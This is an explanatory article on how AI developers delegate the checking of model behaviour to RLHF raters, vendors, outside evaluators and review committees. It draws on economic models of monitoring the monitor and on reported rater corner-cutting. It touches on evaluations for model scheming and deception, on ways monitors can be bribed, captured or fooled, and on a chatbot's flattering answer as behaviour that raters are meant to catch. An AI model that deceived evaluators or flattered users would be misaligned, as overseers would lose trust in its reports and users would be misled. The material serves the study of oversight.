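# Delegated monitoring of AI behaviour: raters, contractors, outside evaluators and review committees

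## Who checks AI behaviour on a developer's behalf?

AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, delegate some of the work of checking how their models behave. They pay contractors to score answers, invite outside organisations to run tests before a release, and set up committees to review the safety evidence. In economists' terms, the principal is the party on whose behalf someone does the checking, the monitor is the person or body that does it, and the monitored party is the person, organisation or system being checked. The monitored party is the model when a contractor scores a chatbot's answers, but the company when an outside organisation examines its safety practices.

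A party that delegates monitoring saves labour and often gains expertise it lacks, but it must then rely on work it did not observe. A developer cannot reread every answer its contractors read, and a member of the public who reads a test report cannot rerun the test.

### From two answers to a trained model

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to follow a prompt. At that stage it will reproduce harmful and useless text along with the rest. Developers correct this mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of answers guide further training. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes the simplest version in four steps. First, people rank a model's answers. The developer then combines the rankings where several people judged the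 same answer, uses them to build a reward model that can score any answer, and trains the main model to produce answers that score higher.

A user might tell a chatbot that he has stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets because he feels fine, and ask whether that was sensible. The model generates two answers. The first congratulates him on listening to his body, while the second points out that his blood pressure may be normal because of the tablets and tells him to ring his doctor. The developer wants a human to judge which answer is better, for this pair and many others.

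The developer sends the work to a vendor, a firm that recruits, pays and manages raters. There may be more than one firm between the developer and the raters. OpenAI runs a project code-named Lily, in which contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and criticise the replies. Mercor, one of the largest vendors, organises that work through a recruitment company called Crossing Hurdles, according to Point.md's *OpenAI angajează contractori pentru a citi conversațiile reale ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT*, a Romanian-language summary of reporting by the technology site 404 Media. The instructions ask contractors to help train ChatGPT to stop being excessively agreeable, so Answer A is the kind of reply they are meant to catch.

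The rater at the end of this chain may know little about the rest of it. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title roughly means "their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a content marketer given the pseudonym Katya. She came across Mercor through a Crossing Hurdles advertisement and was interviewed by an AI system. She agreed to have monitoring software on her computer and joined a chat channel with several hundred other people. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client". On one project, she scored conversations between a chatbot and real users for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions.

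On another, she wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. A single task took hours. A computer can test whether a piece of code runs, but no objective test exists for good financial analysis or advertising copy, so developers pay professionals to write lists of criteria, known as rubrics, for judging them.

The rater who gets the question about the tablets checks both answers against the instructions and picks B. A reviewer, a person who checks raters' work, may then look at the rating. Katya's finished tasks went to other workers for review. Reviewers also answer raters' questions. Fowler, a screenwriter whose account Longreads published, describes queueing on a round-the-clock video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that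 reviewers on OpenAI projects are banned from using AI to do the reviewing. The developer can also test the ratings by comparing them with labels written by its own staff or by measuring how much raters agree with one another.

Say that four people rate the pair and three prefer B. The developer can record a plain win for B, or keep the proportion. Either record then goes into the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number. In the usual formulation, the developer adjusts the reward model until the gap between two numbers matches how often people prefer one answer to the other:

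P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores correspond to an even split among raters, and a score about 1.1 higher for B corresponds to three raters in four choosing B. Because the developer fits the reward model to many pairs at once, the model can also score answers that no person has read.

That last property makes the method affordable. In the final step, the main model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the main model towards answers that score well. If the ratings were sound, the main model becomes more likely to send the next patient to a doctor. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Both versions treat a careless rating the same as a careful one unless someone removes it before training.

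### How many people rate

Figures for chatbot rating alone are hard to come by. The published ones describe either a single company or a much wider industry.

Judging chatbots is part of the wider data annotation industry, which also labels medical scans and street scenes for self-driving cars. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) puts the industry's world revenue in 2024 at between $8.2 billion and $15.1 billion. It estimates that the industry gave about 200,000 people in the United States some earnings that year, in addition to 9,000 full-time jobs. These figures are rough, as the wide revenue range suggests. Scale AI, a large vendor, commissioned the study, according to its *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), and its data contributed to the headcount.

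The vendor Mercor has more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers in its network, its chief executive told Fast Company, as cited in Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. The company says about 30,000 work in a given week, according to 凤凰网. Mercor also says it pays out over $4 million a day at an average of $111 an hour, which would come to about 36,000 hours of paid work daily. Its gross revenue reached an annual rate of roughly $2 billion by June 2026, bianet reports, and PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) gives a valuation of $20 billion in November. Surge AI, a competitor, says it has hundreds of thousands of workers.

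*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes "thousands and thousands" of contractors at OpenAI. One internal document mentions projects with more than 10,000.

These numbers should not be added together, because the same person can be registered with several vendors. Fowler, for example, worked on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Pay also varies too much to describe a typical rater. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a median of $15 an hour, compared with Mercor's $111.

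### Outside evaluators and review committees

Raters produce training data. Outside evaluators are organisations separate from the developer that test its models or safety practices. They report on a model or on the developer's own tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives a developer's account of this work.

In an independent evaluation, outside evaluators use their own methods to test an early version of a model and make a claim about what it can do. Their tests of GPT-5 before its release included how well it could work unaided on long tasks, plan laboratory experiments and attack computer systems. They also looked for scheming and deception. Some evaluators received versions without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

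In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiments and outsiders review its methods and results. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, so it tried to make the model as dangerous as possible by retraining it. Few organisations outside the large developers could have run this experiment. The outside reviewers instead spent several weeks examining the work and recommending changes. OpenAI made some of those changes and published its reasons for declining others.

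OpenAI also asks specialists to probe a model directly. It gave experts a version that refuses no request and had them test it on biological scenarios they devised. The experts then scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. Their scores are structured judgements, more like a rater's output than a laboratory report, though the experts are judging a danger and their scores feed into a decision about release.

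Summaries of such work appear in the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model. Some evaluators also publish their own reports. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's.

A review committee examines safety evidence and then advises or decides on a release or a policy. It usually depends on evidence that staff, raters and outside evaluators have already gathered, so even a conscientious committee can miss faults in their work. OpenAI lists an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI and a Global Physician Network among the groups that guide its work on mental health, and describes both as advisory. A committee that can also hold back a release has more power, at least formally.

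### Who the principal is

In rating, the developer is the principal. It pays for the judgements, and bad ones make its product worse, so it has good reason to want honest work. The vendor is the developer's agent and in turn relies on raters and reviewers.

Coyne separates three roles that a rater may play for a developer. A rater may apply the designers' own judgement to cases they have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule any rating they think wrong. A rater may instead supply evidence, about a fact or about what a community finds offensive, and then the designers have some reason to change their minds when a rater disagrees with them. Or raters may hold a kind of authority, as a representative sample of the people who will live with the system. Checking raters fits the first role best, because testing them against the designers' answers makes little sense if the developer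 asked them in order to learn what other people think.

Outside evaluation has a different principal, the public. The public most needs the results because it bears much of the risk from a dangerous model and cannot test the model before release. Yet it normally neither hires the evaluator nor gives it access. OpenAI says it invites the evaluators, decides which versions of the model they may use, offers to pay them, and reviews and approves what they publish for confidentiality and accuracy. It also says that payment never depends on the results and that some evaluators decline it. These are real protections, but the developer still chooses who evaluates it.

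Developers sometimes want honest evaluation. A company has its own reasons to find out that a model is dangerous before its customers do, and the gpt-oss review led OpenAI to change its procedure. But a developer may still want to keep a bad result private, even when publishing it would serve the public.

A review committee that a company's board sets up to check on management has the board as its principal. If the committee's mandate is to protect the public, the public is a second principal, though it did not appoint the members and cannot dismiss them.

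### Four failures, and honest error

Skimming means taking pay for checking that was not done, or keeping part of the money meant for it. IBTimes Australia reports that one contractor who had worked for several firms told 404 Media they sometimes ignored the answers and chose at random. A vendor skims if it bills for two independent ratings of each pair but collects only one. Paying by the task increases the temptation to skim. A journalist in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, for example, earned more when she completed more tasks.

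Misreporting means reporting something other than what the check found, or withholding it. The same contractor sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose. This requires at least a glance at the answers, and it pushes the reward model in the wrong direction, whereas random choices add noise. Withholding is harder to judge because it depends on who the principal is. Suppose an evaluator tells the developer everything, and the developer then refuses permission to publish one finding. The evaluator has reported in full if the principal is the developer, but not if it is the public, whether or not the evaluator had any choice.

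Collusion is an open or tacit agreement between a monitor and the party it monitors to deceive the principal. An evaluator might leave an alarming result out of its report on the understanding that the developer will hire it again next year. An evaluator acting alone could also produce a misleading report, but in collusion two parties are hiding the same fact and each has a reason to protect the other.

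Capture is a monitor's drift towards the interests of the party it checks, without any agreement between them. For example, a committee member who has spent three years in meetings with the same engineers might come to share their sense of which risks are worth raising. She reports what she believes, so asking her whether she is honest would not reveal the problem.

A monitor can also make an honest error, doing the work and reporting the result faithfully but getting it wrong. Conditions in the rating business make many such errors likely. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of respondents said that they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half felt that it was often too short for accurate work. One rater told bianet that guidelines kept changing and that team leaders rarely answered questions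 about them.

Time pressure makes skimming harder to distinguish from honest work. A rater who has two minutes for a five-minute judgement will guess. That is honest if she marks the answer as a guess, but if she presents it as a considered judgement, she has taken pay for checking she did not do, even if she had little choice. A vote for Answer A looks the same whether the rater chose at random, misread the instructions, meant to do harm or sincerely thought the man was right to stop taking his tablets.

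## Why does hiring a monitor create a second monitoring problem?

A developer that pays a rater to compare answers can see that the rater chose Answer A, but not how the rater reached that judgement. It could hire a reviewer to watch the rater, but then it would depend on the reviewer's work, which it can't see either. Economists studied this problem in firms, banks and government departments decades before anyone rated chatbots. Their models give the conditions under which hiring a monitor is still worthwhile, and the cost of keeping one honest.

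### The monitor who keeps the profits

In modern economics, the question of who monitors the monitor goes back to Alchian and Demsetz's *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). They considered teams that produce something together. A member who works harder bears all of the extra effort but receives only a share of the extra proceeds, so everyone works less than would be best for the group. A monitor could observe what each person contributes and set pay to match. Because a monitor can slack off too, Alchian and Demsetz proposed making the monitor the residual claimant, the person who keeps whatever money remains after paying everyone else and who therefore loses money by overlooking a shirker.

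Rahman (2010), in a draft of *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, pointed to a flaw in making the monitor the owner. If the monitor's reports determine the workers' wages, then once the work is done, every favourable report reduces the monitor's own profit. Ownership gives the monitor a reason to watch closely, but also a reason to understate what the workers did. AI developers face a similar conflict when they test their own models.

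### One monitor for many investors

Diamond published a different answer in 1984, in a model of banks. Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, gives a simple version with numbers. Delegating the monitoring to one person pays when

K + D ≤ min[S, m × K]

Here K is the cost of monitoring once, and D is the cost of delegation, meaning the cost of keeping the monitor honest. S is the loss that monitoring prevents, and m is the number of people who would otherwise each have to monitor. Hiring one monitor and keeping that monitor honest must together cost no more than going without monitoring, and no more than having everyone monitor separately.

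In Diamond's example, a borrower needs $1 million from 10,000 investors who have $100 each. The project will return $1.4 million with probability 0.8 and $1 million with probability 0.2. Only the borrower sees the actual return, and he can keep anything he does not report. It would cost each investor $200 to learn enough about the business to check his figures. If they all did, they would spend $2 million, twice the size of the loan.

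Without monitoring, the investors can only demand a fixed sum and close the business if the borrower pays less. One time in five, he has a bad year and cannot pay, so they destroy a business worth $1 million, for an average loss of $200,000. A monitor who knew the true figures could accept $1 million in a bad year and insist on the full sum in a good one. Using a single monitor would save $200,000 for $200 of work, so delegation is worthwhile as long as its cost, D, is below $199,800.

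The investors cannot tell whether the monitor, whom Diamond calls the banker, did the work or reported the results honestly. His solution is for the banker to promise them a fixed payment and lose the bank if the payment falls short. This achieves nothing with a single loan, because the investors want to earn 5%. The banker must therefore promise them more than $1 million, and the bank fails in every year that is bad for the borrower.

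If two loans succeed or fail independently, the profit on a good loan can cover the shortfall on a bad one. The bank then fails only if both borrowers have a bad year, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The banker must still earn enough to make monitoring worthwhile. With only two loans that is expensive, since the banker expects to receive $122,000 for monitoring that costs $400. Even so, the borrowers pay 18.875% interest instead of the 31.25% they would pay without a bank.

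Diversification lowers the cost of delegation because it makes the monitor's results depend less on luck. With a single loan, a missed payment reveals little about the banker, so investors who close the bank over it often punish someone who did everything right. With hundreds of independent loans, good and bad years average out, so a diligent banker almost never misses a payment and investors almost never have to close the bank. As the number of loans grows, the delegation cost D approaches zero. Diamond adds that this is too optimistic, because real borrowers tend to get into trouble at the same time.

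A rater who judges hundreds of pairs a week resembles Diamond's diversified banker more than an evaluator who tests one model a year does. But the comparison holds only if the rater's errors are independent of one another. If the rater has misunderstood one guideline, hundreds of judgements will be wrong for the same reason. Diamond's investors can also see whether they have been paid without inspecting the bank's records, while developers have no equivalent check.

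### A supervisor, an agent and a bribe

Diamond's banker might cheat alone, but *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper, published as an article in 1986) considers what happens when the monitor colludes with the monitored party. Tirole's model has three levels: a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who reports on the agent. His examples include an owner who has a head waiter supervise a waiter, and a firm that has an auditor report on a company the firm is taking over.

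If the supervisor and the agent cannot make side deals, and supervision takes no effort, the principal can simply pay the supervisor the same amount whatever the report contains, which removes any reason to lie. This stops working once the agent can secretly reward the supervisor, because a flat wage gives the supervisor no reason to refuse. Tirole expected most of these hidden rewards to take forms other than money. For example, an outside evaluator could be swayed by the hope of being invited to test the next model.

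*Lecture 4. Supervision, Collusion and Delegation*, a set of university lecture notes, reduces Tirole's model to a case that can be worked out by hand. A principal wants a job done that is worth at least 2 to her. It costs the agent either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and only he knows which. If she offers him 1, he always accepts. If she offers nothing, he accepts only when the job costs him nothing, so half the time it doesn't get done. Since the job is worth at least 2 to her, she offers 1, even though she overpays half the time.

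The principal now hires a supervisor for a fee of 0.1. If the agent's cost is 0, the supervisor finds proof of this with probability 0.6, and the principal can then offer the agent 0 instead of 1. If the agent's cost is 1, there is nothing to find. The supervisor therefore finds proof in 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of all cases, which saves the principal 0.30 on average, or 0.20 after the fee.

The agent loses 1 whenever the proof reaches the principal, so he would pay up to 1 to suppress it. A secret payment is worth less to the supervisor than it costs the agent, because it may have to take the form of favours or involve a risk of discovery. Suppose a bribe of 1 is worth 0.5 to the supervisor. The principal can then match the agent's best offer by paying the supervisor 0.5 for each proof. She pays this in 30% of cases, at an average cost of 0.15, which reduces her saving from 0.30 to 0.15. After the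 fee, she keeps 0.05.

This calculation assumes that the principal cannot cut the base fee to offset the reward. A supervisor who expects to earn 0.15 in rewards might accept a lower fee, or none. One with savings might even pay for the position in advance.

| How the principal pays the supervisor | Average pay | Principal's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of 0.1, no bribery possible | 0.10 | 0.20 |
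| Fee of 0.1 plus 0.5 for each proof | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 for each proof, no fee | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 for each proof, supervisor pays 0.05 in advance | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In the last arrangement, the possibility of bribery costs the principal nothing, but the supervisor must have money to put down and be willing to gamble it, which describes few raters. No bribe is paid in any of these cases, because the principal always matches it. Any money she loses goes to preventing bribes, so someone looking for actual bribes would conclude that there had never been a problem.

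A heavier penalty for the agent does not necessarily help. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, studied shareholders who use an auditor to check on a manager. The more the manager stands to lose from a bad report, the larger the bribe he will offer, and the more the shareholders must pay to keep the auditor honest. In the worked example, if proof of a low cost also brought the agent a penalty of 1, he would pay up to 2 to suppress it, and the supervisor's reward would have to double. Kofman and Lawarree conclude that the shareholders should not aim for the greatest possible deterrence, even if auditing is free and punishments can be unlimited.

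The supervisor and the agent can also collude before any monitoring takes place. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, consider an agent who pays the supervisor not to look. The supervisor then has no evidence to hide, and an outsider would find it hard to tell a bribed supervisor from one who had merely skimmed the work.

An agent can use threats as well as bribes to keep a monitor from reporting him. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, consider an agent who can retaliate against a monitor for reporting him. The more closely the principal's interventions follow the monitor's reports, the more easily the agent can infer that the monitor reported him and punish the monitor for it.

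Tirole argued that supervisors and agents who deal with each other for years have more chances to return favours, so a principal may prefer short relationships even though she loses the benefit of experience. He saw this as one reason why consulting firms exist and why some civil servants move from post to post. He also expected organisations to rely on impersonal rules, because a supervisor with little discretion can do few favours for an agent.

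### Proof and opinion

The reward of 0.5 works because the supervisor in the example has hard information, which is evidence that its holder can hide but cannot forge. When the agent's cost is 1, no proof exists, so the supervisor cannot produce any, whatever the reward. A supervisor with soft information could invent it as well as hide it.

Suppose the supervisor only gives an opinion about the agent's cost, and the principal pays the supervisor 0.5 for each report that the cost is low. The supervisor will then always report a low cost. If the job is worth 3 to the principal and she believes these reports, she always offers the agent nothing and gets the job done half the time. That is worth 1.5 to her on average, and she keeps 0.9 after paying the supervisor's reward and fee. Without a supervisor, she would have offered the agent 1 and kept 2.

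The principal could go back to a flat fee, which removes the supervisor's reason to invent findings but leaves him free to sell favourable ones. Tirole describes a production engineer who inspects a sample of a worker's output for faults and can understate the number he finds. The principal sees only that the goods were delivered, so the worker and the engineer do best by agreeing on whatever report pays them the most together. The principal learns nothing from that report and has no reason to hire the engineer at any wage, even though Tirole assumes that an honest engineer would be worth his wage.

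The result holds only if the principal sees nothing else. If she later observes something related to true quality, such as customers' complaints, she can tie the engineer's pay to that. *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2021) studies an intermediate case, in which a supervisor can falsify a finding only with the help of the people it concerns, as when researchers control the data from a drug trial. Such a supervisor can sell a good report but cannot threaten anyone with an invented bad one.

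Soft evidence also makes more frequent audits more valuable. Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, found that audit frequency does not matter if the auditor is honest, or if a colluding auditor can conceal evidence but not forge it. If the auditor can forge evidence, the principal gains from more frequent audits as well as more accurate ones.

### When delegation pays despite collusion

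A principal can gain by delegating monitoring even when she could avoid the second monitoring problem by observing the agent herself. Strausz (1997) showed this in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, using a model in which the principal and the supervisor are equally good at observing the agent, so the supervisor contributes no expertise. The principal gains because she can fine-tune the supervisor's incentives to monitor more easily than her own, and because she can make promises about wages that nobody would believe if she did the checking.

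If an employer promises a bonus for good work and inspects the work herself, she can avoid paying once the work is finished by not inspecting it. The worker foresees this and makes no effort. A supervisor who does not pay the bonus has no such reason to skip the inspection, so the promise becomes believable. Strausz found that delegation remains the best choice even when the supervisor and the worker can collude, although, as Rahman notes, he assumed hard evidence.

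A developer's promise to hold back a dangerous model is similarly weak if its own staff run the decisive test, because the company can avoid the cost of keeping the promise by testing less thoroughly. This is an argument for giving the test to someone who does not lose money when the model fails.

Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, identified a case in which collusion costs the principal nothing extra. It requires that the supervisor monitor the agent's effort and that the evidence be hard. The worked example suggests why effort matters. The agent there does not choose his cost, so half of all jobs will have a low cost whatever the principal does, and she must keep paying for proof of it. But an agent can choose not to shirk. If a reward for proof of shirking deters him, no proof ever turns up and the principal never pays the reward.

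Kessler concludes that principals do better to monitor what an agent does than to audit what the agent knows. In AI oversight, checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised is monitoring what it does, while checking whether its model is dangerous is closer to auditing what it knows. By this reasoning, an honest answer about danger would cost more.

A principal can also send in a second auditor. The model in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* has a free internal auditor who may collude and an expensive external auditor who never does. The best contract may call in the external auditor at random, because the threat of a check is enough to deter collusion. In the worked example, a bribe is worth 0.5 to the supervisor. If the supervisor would lose 5 by being exposed, a one-in-ten chance of exposure is enough to offset the bribe.

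This assumes that the external auditor is incorruptible and that the principal will send one. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) dropped the second assumption and found that if the principal cannot commit in advance to auditing, an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can be completely useless, and even very heavy penalties for fraud do not help. They treat this as a reason for principals to want independent external auditors.

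Replacing the incorruptible auditor with another fallible monitor does not solve the problem either. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) considers a chain of monitors, each watching the next, who care only about material rewards. Any two neighbours can make a corrupt deal to avoid a punishment. If rewards and punishments have any upper limit, monitoring fails along the whole chain, however long it is. The result is this pessimistic partly because the model assumes that nobody in the chain would refuse a bribe on principle.

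*On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) models a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. If she offers a reward large enough to keep the dishonest auditors from taking bribes, she must also pay it to the honest ones, who would never have taken a bribe. When most auditors are honest, she may save money by offering no reward and tolerating some corruption, although the dishonest auditors then weaken deterrence.

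Che and colleagues found another reason to tolerate collusion, which applies when supervisors make honest mistakes. Two agents work on a team, and the supervisor's impression of how hard each one tried is sometimes random. If the contract already gives both agents good reason to work, a report that both shirked is almost certainly wrong, and punishing them for it would make working less attractive. The principal does better to pay them as though the supervisor had reported that both worked. The supervisor and both agents then have nothing to gain by falsifying that report. The result holds only for supervisors of moderate accuracy and does not hold when there is a single agent.

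### Testing the monitor with deliberate violations

Most of these models assume that the supervisor looks. Rahman (2012) designed a contract for monitors for whom looking takes effort and who alone see the result, as a rater does. In the example that opens his 2010 draft, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, or for finding none, he will report whichever result earns the bonus without counting.

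Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports that the till balances. He can be sure of earning his wage only by counting.

Rahman's payment formulas show how large the wage must be. Suppose Ann takes money one night in ten and counting takes Bob effort worth 1. She pays him about 1.11 for correctly reporting a balance and 10 for correctly reporting a mismatch. If he counts every night, he earns 2 on average, or 1 after subtracting his effort. If he never counts, he earns 1 on average whether he always reports a balance, which is right nine nights in ten, or always reports a mismatch, which is right one night in ten. Guessing is therefore no better than counting, and counting becomes better if Ann raises both payments slightly.

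If Ann tampered only one night in a hundred, she would have to pay 100 for a correctly reported mismatch. Rarer tests need larger rewards, so a principal with a limited budget must test more often. Rahman points out that tests can also reduce output. In another of his examples, the principal secretly tells a worker to shirk to see whether the monitor notices, and loses the work. He suggests a harmless test instead, such as having the worker change the colour of his socks.

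The scheme has two weak points. Anyone who knows when Ann has tampered can sell that knowledge to Bob, who then has no need to count. Rahman found that the principal cannot prevent this sale when there is only one worker, but can design payments that prevent it when there are two. The contract also depends on no one else robbing the till. If a thief took money on a night when Ann had not, Bob would lose his wage by honestly reporting the gap. This does not happen in the model, because the same contract gives the worker enough reason to behave.

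Rahman also answers the worry that every monitor needs another. Suppose Bob finds a shortcut that, whatever happens to the till, makes his reports just as accurate as if he had counted. Ann could never detect the shortcut, but she doesn't need to, because it does the same job. She only has to discourage shortcuts that would change his reports, and her secret tests expose those. The regress therefore stops with her, provided she runs the tests honestly and Bob cannot buy the answers.

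Rahman collected many real examples of the practice, including airport screening machines that add images of bombs to scans of luggage and shops that hire people to pose as customers. The gold items that some developers hide among raters' ordinary tasks work the same way. The principal must know the right answer to the test, as Ann does because she took the money. A developer can more easily plant an answer that contains a false date than one whose tone is slightly too flattering, because careful people may disagree about whether the tone is too flattering.

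### Where AI oversight departs from the models

Developers can't verify most judgements of a model's behaviour. When a rater prefers Answer B, there is no document the developer could ask to see as evidence. Some findings can be checked. If an evaluator reports that a model wrote a working attack on a computer system, the developer can run the attack. But the developer can't check a report that a model showed no sign of deception in the same way, because it reads the same whether the evaluator searched for a month or an afternoon.

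Rewarding evaluators for each dangerous behaviour they find would encourage them to search, as the reward for proofs does in the worked example. This would be fairly safe for working attacks, which are hard to fake, but much less safe for findings of deception. An evaluator could contrive a situation, observe the model doing something odd in it, and present the result as a discovery. Whether the situation was contrived is again a matter of opinion.

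Misconduct in AI monitoring may also never come to light. A rater's careless vote is one of many thousands used to train the reward model, and no later event can be traced to it. A dangerous ability that an evaluator missed may stay unused for years. Penalties deter less when exposure is this unlikely. If a supervisor gains 0.5 from a bribe, deterrence takes a penalty of 5 when the chance of exposure is one in ten, but 500 when it is one in a thousand. Few contractors could pay a fine that large, and it would bankrupt a small evaluation firm.

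The bribery models also apply only if someone can offer a bribe. A chatbot has nothing to give the person rating it, so the rater is more like Bob than Tirole's supervisor, and the main danger is that nobody checks the chatbot's answers. Collusion is more plausible between people. A vendor may employ both the rater and the reviewer who checks the rater's work, and it loses money if the reviewer rejects too much. A developer can offer an evaluator access, publicity and future contracts.

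In nearly all of this theory, the principal writes the monitor's contract, deciding what to reward, when to send a second auditor and how to punish a false report. A developer can set these terms for its raters, but the public cannot set them for an outside evaluator, because the developer being evaluated does.

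## How do raters and their vendors cut corners, and what does that do to a model?

Journalists have documented raters skipping their work as far back as 2023, relying mostly on leaked documents and workers who asked for anonymity. They have good evidence of what raters sent to vendors, but much less of how much of that work developers used, which is what matters for a model.

### Raters who pass the work to a chatbot

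In September 2026, Cox reported for 404 Media that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost work for using AI to do their jobs. He had internal documents and interviews with three contractors, two of whom said this had happened. One contractor said colleagues used AI all the time and that, in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. A contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox what they said was a termination letter, in which the employer complained about the "authenticity" of their work.

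Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox that the company's contracts forbid using language models on projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI gave no detailed reply in the article, according to IBTimes Australia. The dismissals show that some raters use AI despite the ban and that vendors catch some of them, but not how common the practice is, because nobody has counted the raters who were not caught.

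HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("'Inbreeding' in Artificial Intelligence") summarises New Scientist's interviews with several workers who had got away with using AI. One, given the name Alice, said that every company she had worked for had clear rules against using AI and tried to enforce them, but that she doubted they could stop it. She thought only careless people get caught, since anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs of machine writing. Another, Bob, broke the rule and was later promoted to a job that involved finding others who broke it. He said that managers' attitudes ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban.

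A third worker, Carol, began by asking a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income over a mistake. At that point she was arguably being more careful than the rules required. Then she found it easier to put everything through the chatbot, and it would be hard to say exactly when she began cutting corners. She now uses one model to invent a scenario and a second to produce the files that go with it.

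Cox and others connect the practice with model collapse, in which models trained on machine-written text get worse over successive rounds. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that collapse is a worst case and probably isn't happening, because even 10% human data is enough to prevent it. The developer's loss of an independent opinion looks like a more immediate problem. Contractors on Project Lily were hired to find replies that are too agreeable, and one who asks ChatGPT to judge a reply is relying on a system with the same fault.

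Researchers have measured AI use among crowd workers, who take small jobs on online platforms, but not among the specialists whom vendors like Mercor recruit. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that AI had done 33% to 46% of the work in their study, according to Equity Mates' *the people paid to train ai are outsourcing their work to ai*. In a newer test described in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Their detection rules flagged 8% of 50 respondents on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

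The samples are small and the rules may have misjudged some people, but these problems are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so a single figure for "crowd workers" means little without the name of the platform. All the respondents had approval rates above 98%, meaning earlier clients had accepted nearly everything they submitted. On Mechanical Turk, at least, a high approval rate did not indicate that a person had done the work.

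The contractor who chose answers at random, or picked the worst on purpose, admitted feeling guilty at first. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too, but told Cox it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse". No other rater in these reports describes deliberate sabotage, and nobody has estimated how many raters do it.

### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

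Scale AI ran a programme called Bulba Experts as part of its work on Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini. It was supposed to staff the programme with specialists in the relevant fields. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises what Inc. magazine found in internal documents about this work. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what Scale called spam in the documents: gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT.

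Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid because Scale could not catch them all. Some of those it caught came back using a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, said that Google's projects required people with certain degrees but nobody verified them. The manager also said that the team that assigned contributors once sent over 800 spammers together, who then spammed every task. Scale's memos told staff to reject or remove contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. That would have shut out honest workers in those countries and done little to stop spammers who used a VPN.

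Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies, and its spokesperson said the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". This is compatible with the main finding, since a vendor can receive a lot of spam and still filter it out. The manager's remark that there were too few people to track the spammers down is a reason to doubt that the filter caught everything, but it is not evidence of what Google received. Inc. said only that the episode "raises the question" of whether unqualified workers had muddied Google's data (quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management*, 2025). Landymore wonders whether the spam could explain the mistakes in Google's AI search summaries, but gives no evidence that it does.

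Scale was also careless with its instructions. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider reviewed 85 of the company's project documents, totalling thousands of pages, that anyone with the link could open. Outsiders could also edit some of them. At least seven were confidential manuals for Google projects, and an unqualified person could have learned from such manuals what an acceptable submission looked like.

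### The trade in rater accounts

The manager at Scale complained that nobody checked who the contributors were. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a market in worker accounts that depends on this lack of checks. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale, pays according to what is customary in a worker's country, so an account registered in Spain or Canada earns far more than one registered in Kenya. People sell these accounts in Facebook and WhatsApp groups, or lend them to a worker abroad and split the pay. Accounts at other companies, including Prolific, are also offered in the groups.

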